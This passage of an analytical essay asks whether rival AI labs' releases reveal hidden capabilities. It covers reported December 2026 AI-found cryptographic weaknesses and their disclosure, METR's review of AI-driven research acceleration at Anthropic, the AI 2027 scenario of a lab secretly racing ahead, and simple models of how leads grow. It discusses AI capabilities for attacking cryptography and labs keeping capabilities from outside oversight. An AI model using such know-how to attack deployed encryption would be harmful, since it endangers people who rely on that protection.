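That move had already begun because a large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could solve both of the older problems quickly. The US standards body NIST has approved post-quantum replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), post-quantum encryption protected most of the human traffic on the company's network by October 2025. Signatures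 were much further behind. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* cites figures showing that just over half of the website certificates issued in November 2026 contained a key from the elliptic curve P-256.

### From rumours to a joint statement

Around 24 November, Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas, wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain" the laboratories were withholding major discoveries that affected cryptography. He also passed on a rumour that one or both had found a fast way to factor large numbers, though he did not know how much to believe it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) notes that the comment is now struck through. On 28 November an app developer posted that a laboratory had cracked 2048-bit RSA,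 and Elon Musk replied that he had heard this from a few people.

Other clues concerned a different result. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that an organiser of a recent cryptography workshop at MIT changed a session's title from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". An Anthropic engineer drew attention to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of more than 20 cryptographers. Then Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's paper, which he said had been part of a briefing he received. The hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, was meant to hide the words, but someone had recovered them by the next morning, according to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

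On the evening of 30 November, Anthropic released four theoretical papers on lattices, with results from unreleased Claude models. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA asymptotically faster than earlier methods, meaning that it is faster once the keys are long enough. Suppose, with invented formulas, that an old method needs 2^(n/10) steps for a key of size n and a new one needs 2^((log₂ n)²). At n = 256, the old method is faster, needing about 2^26 steps against 2^64. At n = 4,096, the new method is faster, needing 2^144 steps against about 2^410. Anthropic said its algorithm helps only at key sizes much larger than anyone uses.

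CIRG agreed that the attack did not come close to threatening the standards, and advised organisations to continue moving to them at the highest security level each application could support. It also recommended combining systems based on different mathematics, so that one discovery could not defeat both. Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, said the result did not appear to apply to RSA. For two days it was reasonable to think that the rumours were an exaggerated account of these papers.

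On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) published two statements about discoveries by leading AI companies. In the first, which it signed alone, it said that the discoveries posed a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the second, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director jointly said that the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements and that the agencies did not answer its questions.

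Both statements could be true. The NSA addressed its warning to people who run national security systems, some of whose secrets must be kept for decades. It also said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages to read once they could decrypt them. A weakness that takes years to turn into a working attack would matter a great deal to those operators, but very little to someone checking a bank balance that week. The agencies have not given this explanation, however.

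Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, backed the government's advice the same day. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, calling the matter "a big deal". He confirmed that his company had received a briefing but said he could not give all the details yet.

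On 5 December, the companies confirmed in the joint statement, which OpenAI published, that the government had been referring to their discoveries and that these were unrelated to the lattice papers. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

### What the companies have not disclosed

Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected systems. The NSA's guidance tells operators of national security systems to remove several unapproved methods, including some widely used by websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the NSA does not describe these methods as broken or weakened and suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap for systems that cannot yet upgrade.

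Outsiders searched the guidance for clues anyway. Several cryptographers, including Alfred Menezes of the University of Waterloo, pointed to P-256, and by 4 December Google and Mozilla had announced that their browsers would move away from it. The NSA had already dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015, which weakens this as evidence of an undisclosed flaw. Mozilla said it had no inside information. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, told Reuters that the browser makers' decisions did not indicate that they believed anyone had a practical attack on P-256.

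The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates. They have not said whether both models found the same weakness or how much computing power an attack would need. The word "weakness" covers a wide range of results, which can include one that reduces the work of an attack enormously but still leaves it impossible in practice.

Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and "valid" but saw no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarises reporting from the Financial Times. The companies brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027 despite the expense and disruption, which suggests that they take the discovery seriously. Under an executive order from June 2026, US agencies have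 until 2030 to move the key exchange of their most important systems and until 2031 to move signatures.

### Matching a capability without revealing it

A rival matches a capability when its own internal model can do the same thing, but reveals it only when people outside the company learn of it. Both companies had found weaknesses within a few months, so the check would have worked very well if it required only matching. But neither company released its model or published its finding on its own, so the second of the four steps of exposure, demonstrating the capability, failed at both.

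The usual measurements don't apply to this case. There is no release lag because neither company had released the model it was testing. The holding time had not ended by 5 December. The catch-up time could be a day or several months, and the dates needed to calculate it are among the details the companies decided to keep secret. "Matched" may be too strong a word if one company's finding is much more serious than the other's.

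A later release may not reveal much either. Both companies are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop them helping anyone attack widely used cryptography. If the safeguards work, customers could use the new models for months without seeing that they can do this, just as users of Claude Fable 5 could learn little about its hacking skill.

Earlier that year, in July, researchers at Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a shortened version of the common cipher AES. The company described both results in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) and said that neither affected any production system. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route. The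 public could therefore compare in July what the two companies' models had done to the same scheme, which was not possible in December.

Nobody was using HAWK, and publishing an attack on it helped researchers choose better standards. An attack on a system in daily use, however, could help criminals and spies if it were published. Both laboratories therefore had the same good reason to keep quiet in December, and competition gave neither a strong reason to disclose. Two cases can't establish a rule, but these suggest that rivals are least likely to expose the capabilities that could do the most harm.

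Both companies also reported their findings promptly to the government and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. Before the rumours began, according to the Financial Times, the NSA had asked both to restrict such research to small teams working closely with the agency. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that describes the request as a suspension, and adds that the companies appeared to be continuing their tests. If each company knew that the other had received the same request, it had less reason to fear that its rival would publish first. It is unclear when either learned of the other's work.

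Unlike the public, officials could therefore compare two confidential reports and see that more than one company had the capability.

### The trouble with hints

Gossip and inference led some outsiders to suspect hidden results that no rival had revealed. Aaronson was right that the laboratories had important undisclosed results, although nobody has confirmed the rumour about factoring. Analysts at SemiAnalysis noticed that OpenAI's recent mathematics results included nothing on cryptography, and wondered what the laboratories were holding back. Their suspicion was right, but the omission was weak evidence for it, because OpenAI would also have had nothing to publish if it had tried and failed.

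The details that reached the public were much less reliable. Many people believed a laboratory had broken RSA, and Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into the claim. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the situation "a clown show" because the laboratories had stayed silent while the rumours spread. Some critics suspected marketing. Metz notes that Anthropic's share price jumped on 30 November amid the rumours, but the jump had other possible causes.

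CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped* reports that Vinod Vaikuntanathan, the CIRG member who hosted the MIT workshop, said discussion of AI breaking cryptography had become exaggerated, but he wanted researchers to test existing systems with the best models. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) blames commentators for not waiting and says the creation of CIRG alarmed people when it should have reassured them. She advises the public to rely on independent cryptographers and established disclosure procedures. That works well for the lattice papers, which cryptographers could read, but independent experts can say much less about results that only the companies, officials and a few briefed partners have seen.

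Elliot Glazer, a mathematician, called the weeks of secrecy over the lattice paper "shameful" and said the secrecy had caused needless panic. His criticism is fair for that paper, which endangered nobody. But thezvi replies that critics went on to assume there was nothing else to worry about, and were proved wrong two days later.

A laboratory can be more precise about a weakness without publishing an attack. Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* describes how Google handled an earlier result, a way for a future quantum computer to break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography with fewer resources. Google published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that its author has something with a stated property without revealing the thing itself. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to do something similar, which would have ended the argument over whether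 their claims were real.

It would also have shown attackers which system to study. OpenAI's competitors benefited greatly from learning that o1 worked, even without knowing how it was built, and a hostile government could benefit in the same way from a proof that a particular system has a flaw. The December statements already provided some of this benefit by revealing that AI models have found such weaknesses.

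### Whether a close rival hastened the disclosure

The case can also support a more hopeful view of competition. In their joint statement, the companies argued that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A developer that believes it is years ahead can let the world change its encryption slowly and in private, but once it sees a competitor find something similar, it has to assume that others can too.

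Suppose that replacing the weak systems takes 12 months. If hostile researchers have a 1% chance each month of finding the same weakness, the chance that they find it before the work is done is

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%

At 5% a month it is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

The percentages are invented, but a second laboratory's success is a good reason to move from the lower estimate towards the higher one, and therefore to warn people sooner. On this reading, the rival brought disclosure forward without publishing anything.

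There are at least two other explanations for the timing. The rumours may have forced an announcement. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* cites Axios's view that the statement of 5 December was meant to calm fears and coordinate the message. Or the authorities may have had to say something even without the rumours, because millions of organisations must replace their encryption and nobody can ask them all in secret. If that was the reason, the case is a poor guide to hidden advances that don't require the public to act, such as a company's model becoming very good at AI research.

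The withheld dates would help to distinguish between these explanations. If officials began preparing a public warning soon after the second laboratory reported its finding, and before the rumours of late November, near-parity probably mattered. If they had been planning a warning since the first report, the second laboratory's finding had little effect. If they had no plan until the rumours spread, the leak was the main cause. Internal messages could show whether either company argued for an earlier announcement because of the other's result.

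The best comparison would be a similar weakness that only one laboratory had found. If that laboratory also warned the public within months, a close rival would seem unnecessary. But if it kept quiet, outsiders would not know the case existed.

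## If a leader's research sped up in secret

OpenAI and Anthropic reported similar discoveries in cryptography at about the same time, and rivals have matched most other advances within months. Those lags would be a poor guide to a company's lead if its unreleased models began to speed up its research. Its rivals could not use those models, so they might fall further behind every month without knowing it.

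### A company that keeps its best models for research

The most detailed account of how a leader's research might speed up in secret is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Its leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, trains its models above all to be good at AI research, so that each one helps build the next. At the start of the scenario, the other companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain.

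Early in the story, rivals' releases work as a check. Several competitors, including an open-weight developer, match OpenBrain's public model in early 2026, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1, a better model it had been using internally.

In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2 but doesn't release it. The company cites the model's dangers, but mainly wants to focus on its own research. Only a small circle of staff and officials, along with some Chinese spies, knows everything the model can do. In July the trailing American companies release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of its current internal model. The public first hears of the strongest model, Agent-4, in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*.

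The rivals in the story reveal something, about six months late, and they push OpenBrain into showing a little more. But none of them has anything like Agent-4. By then, OpenBrain's models have made its algorithmic progress (better training methods, as opposed to more chips) two, then three, then four, and finally about 50 times as fast.

The leak in the story is a guess about how such a secret would come out, so it isn't evidence that one would. The same team later gave a smaller estimate of the real lead among American companies, which makes the early part of the story less likely. But the starting gap matters less once one company is moving faster than the rest.

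### How a lag grows

Capability can be measured here in months of ordinary progress, with the leader starting at 0 and a rival four months behind at −4. If the leader doubles its pace for six months, it gains 12 months of ordinary progress and reaches level 12 in month 6. The rival, working unaided at the ordinary pace, reaches level 12 in month 16. The lag grows from 4 months to 10.

More generally, if the leader starts G months ahead and works at s times the ordinary pace for T months, while the rival works at r times the ordinary pace throughout,

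lag = (sT + G) / r − T

For a rival at the ordinary pace (r = 1), the lag is G + (s − 1)T. If the leader had started two months ahead instead of four, the lag would still have reached eight months. At Agent-4's pace, a single month would add 49 months to the lag, at least for the part of progress that comes from better methods.

The result depends heavily on whether the rival speeds up too:

| Rival's pace | Leader's advantage in month 6, in months of ordinary progress | When the rival reaches level 12 | Lag |
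|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary throughout | 10 | month 16 | 10 months |
| 1.5 times ordinary from the start | 7 | month 10.7 | 4.7 months |
| Ordinary until it reaches the leader's starting level in month 4, then double | 8 | month 10 | 4 months |
| Double from the start | 4 | month 8 | 2 months |

The rival that doubles its pace in month 4 is probably the most realistic of these, because AI can speed up a company's research only once the company has a good enough AI. This rival stays four months behind, but each month now contains twice as much progress, so the leader's advantage has doubled from four months of ordinary progress to eight. If both companies double their pace from the start, the lag falls to two months and the rival seems to be catching up, even though the leader's advantage is still four months of ordinary progress.

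Outsiders might not see the speedup. Suppose the leader works at double pace but releases models at the ordinary pace, so that in month 6 its public model is at level 6 and its internal one at level 12. A rival at the ordinary pace would still match each release four months later, so the published lag would not change. But the rival would not reach level 12 until month 16, which makes the real lag ten months.

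### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether any company's research has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

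METR's staff worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, as well as test scores for Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings roughly as much progress as two years did before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

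When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up was only 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became in practice.

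Part of the acceleration shows up only in unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had earlier published in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its figure includes new models Anthropic has not launched. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI) notes that someone with only the public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed.

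METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the speedup. If so, and if the effects of the causes add together, Anthropic would have sped up to about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

The staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought and partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree. If 55% of the work took a twelfth of the time and the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments, took as long as before, the whole would take

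0.45 + 0.55 / 12 ≈ 0.50

of the original time. A 12-fold gain on just over half the work would therefore only double the company's pace.

thezvi says the finding puts events several months ahead of *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain's models double its pace at around the end of 2026. That is his comparison, not the scenario's authors', and the two figures measure different things. The scenario's multiplier applies to algorithmic progress and counts only AI's contribution, while METR's applies to test scores and includes every cause.

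### Inspection found it

METR got its estimate by going inside Anthropic. A rival's release could not have provided it, because the rival's model would have shown only the minimum Anthropic could do at one moment, and detecting a change of pace takes a series of dated measurements. Even well-informed outsiders had expected much less. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

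Anthropic's own disclosures gave a weaker impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In a private version that METR also read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public statement may well have been true, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it how close to two the estimate was.

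The inspection also had limits. Anthropic invited METR, excluded some particularly sensitive topics from the interviews and could redact anything that was not already public. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material, but readers have to trust METR's judgement.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His argument is convenient for Anthropic but not obviously wrong. When a rival reveals a capability by releasing a model, it also spreads that capability, whereas METR told the public about Anthropic's pace without telling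 competitors how to match it.

METR's review doesn't show that Anthropic has pulled away from its rivals. If they had kept to the ordinary pace, a year at double speed would have put Anthropic another 12 months ahead. Yet at the end of November, Amodei still said in an Associated Press story on WPXI's site that American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI and Google may have sped up too. Or Anthropic's new lead may exist only in models it hasn't released, although Amodei's statement would then have been wrong or misleading. METR reviewed only Anthropic, so it could not determine which is true.

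### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

A doubling of research speed that lasts six months weakens the check only modestly. The larger worry is that faster research produces better AI, which makes research faster again. Whether this loop sustains itself depends on how much each new model multiplies the company's research output, f, and how many times as much research each improvement requires as the last one of the same size, h. People make the easy discoveries first, so later improvements require more research. Each improvement takes h/f times as long as the one before.

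With f = 1.5 and h = 1.2 (invented values), a first improvement that takes 10 months leads to others that take 8, 6.4 and 5.1 months. With the values swapped, the later ones take 12.5, 15.6 and 19.5 months, and the acceleration dies out. In both cases, a rival that starts the same loop four months after the leader stays four months behind. In the first case, the leader makes more and more progress in four months, so the same period of secrecy hides a larger advance. In the second, the leader's advantage shrinks because it makes less and less progress in that time.

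METR saw no signs of strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, and no evidence that a lack of data, computing power or better algorithms would block further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these obstacles changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people. As long as the work needs people, they limit how large f can be.

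### Chips and secrets

A rival may be unable to copy the leader's acceleration even if it builds an equally good model. AI systems that do research need chips, and so do their experiments, so a company with a quarter of the leader's computing power can run fewer of both. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, guesses that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. If he is even roughly right, people could download a model as good as the leader's and still not see what it can do at that scale. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but that leaves largely open how much computing power the AI assistants used.

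Secrecy may also slow rivals more than it slows the leader. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks, from finding superconductors to Formula 1 racing, and recorded every attempt that beat the previous best. They explain the pattern of records by two ways of setting one: adjusting one part of the best existing solution, or starting again with something new. If the leader keeps the best solution secret, it can still adjust that solution, but rivals can only beat it by starting again.

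In a series of programming contests, the organisers at first let every contestant see every solution, and later hid solutions for the first two days. Over periods of equal length, contestants set about 2.3 times as many records when solutions were visible as when they were hidden.

In closed data-science contests, current record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, but everyone else's rate fell roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of attempts so far. Luck alone would produce this 1/n decline, since the last of n random draws has a 1/n chance of being the highest. In Yin and Wang's model, the record holder's rate falls only as 1/ln n, so between the 100th and 10,000th attempts it halves, while everyone else's rate falls to a hundredth of what it was.

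Yin and Wang apply their model to frontier AI, where they expect developers with closed models to keep a similar advantage. The contests are an imperfect comparison, because record holders may simply be better programmers and rival laboratories have strong models of their own to adjust. But contestants can usually see the leading score, whereas rivals of a company with a hidden model don't know how well it performs. The company can meanwhile study and use whatever its rivals publish.

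### Gaps that close on one measure and widen on another

The strongest theoretical case for eventual catch-up applies only to some capabilities. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on computing power grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and from methods the whole field shares. On any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing because both developers approach the ceiling. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap generally lasts unless the measure rises extremely slowly (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power).

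One underlying skill can give both results. If a task has n steps and a model makes an error on each with probability ε, independently of the others, the longest task it completes with probability q has about

n ≈ −ln(q) / ε

steps. For a 50% success rate this is 0.693/ε. In the invented example below, the leader and the rival both improve, and the leader improves more:

| | Error per step (leader, rival) | Success on a 10-step task (leader, rival) | Steps completed half the time (leader, rival) |
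|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.1%, 0.2% | 99.0%, 98.0% | 693, 347 |
| Later | 0.001%, 0.004% | 99.99%, 99.96% | 69,000, 17,000 |

The gap on the short task falls from one percentage point to 0.03, but the gap in task length, which is the quantity METR's time horizons measure, grows from about 350 steps to about 52,000.

Some dangerous abilities have a natural threshold. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of reliably helping a user reproduce a software vulnerability. A model that can do this is dangerous, and further improvement adds less danger. Other developers will probably reach such a threshold in time, and a release by one of them could expose what the leader had kept secret. But the speed at which a company's AI does research has no obvious ceiling, so the leader's true speed could rise further and further above the minimum implied by a rival's best model.

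Even on measures with a ceiling, the theory predicts only that the gap eventually closes. Fogelson and colleagues point out that it widens first and may take a long time to close. They also acknowledge that a leader can slow the others by keeping better methods secret, though the others still catch up on these measures as long as the field shares some progress.

A test with a ceiling can also make the gap appear to close too soon. Suppose every model at level 5 or above gets full marks. The rival at the ordinary pace reaches level 5 in month 9 and ties with the leader that doubled its pace for six months. If that leader returned to the ordinary pace after month 6, it is at level 15 in month 9.
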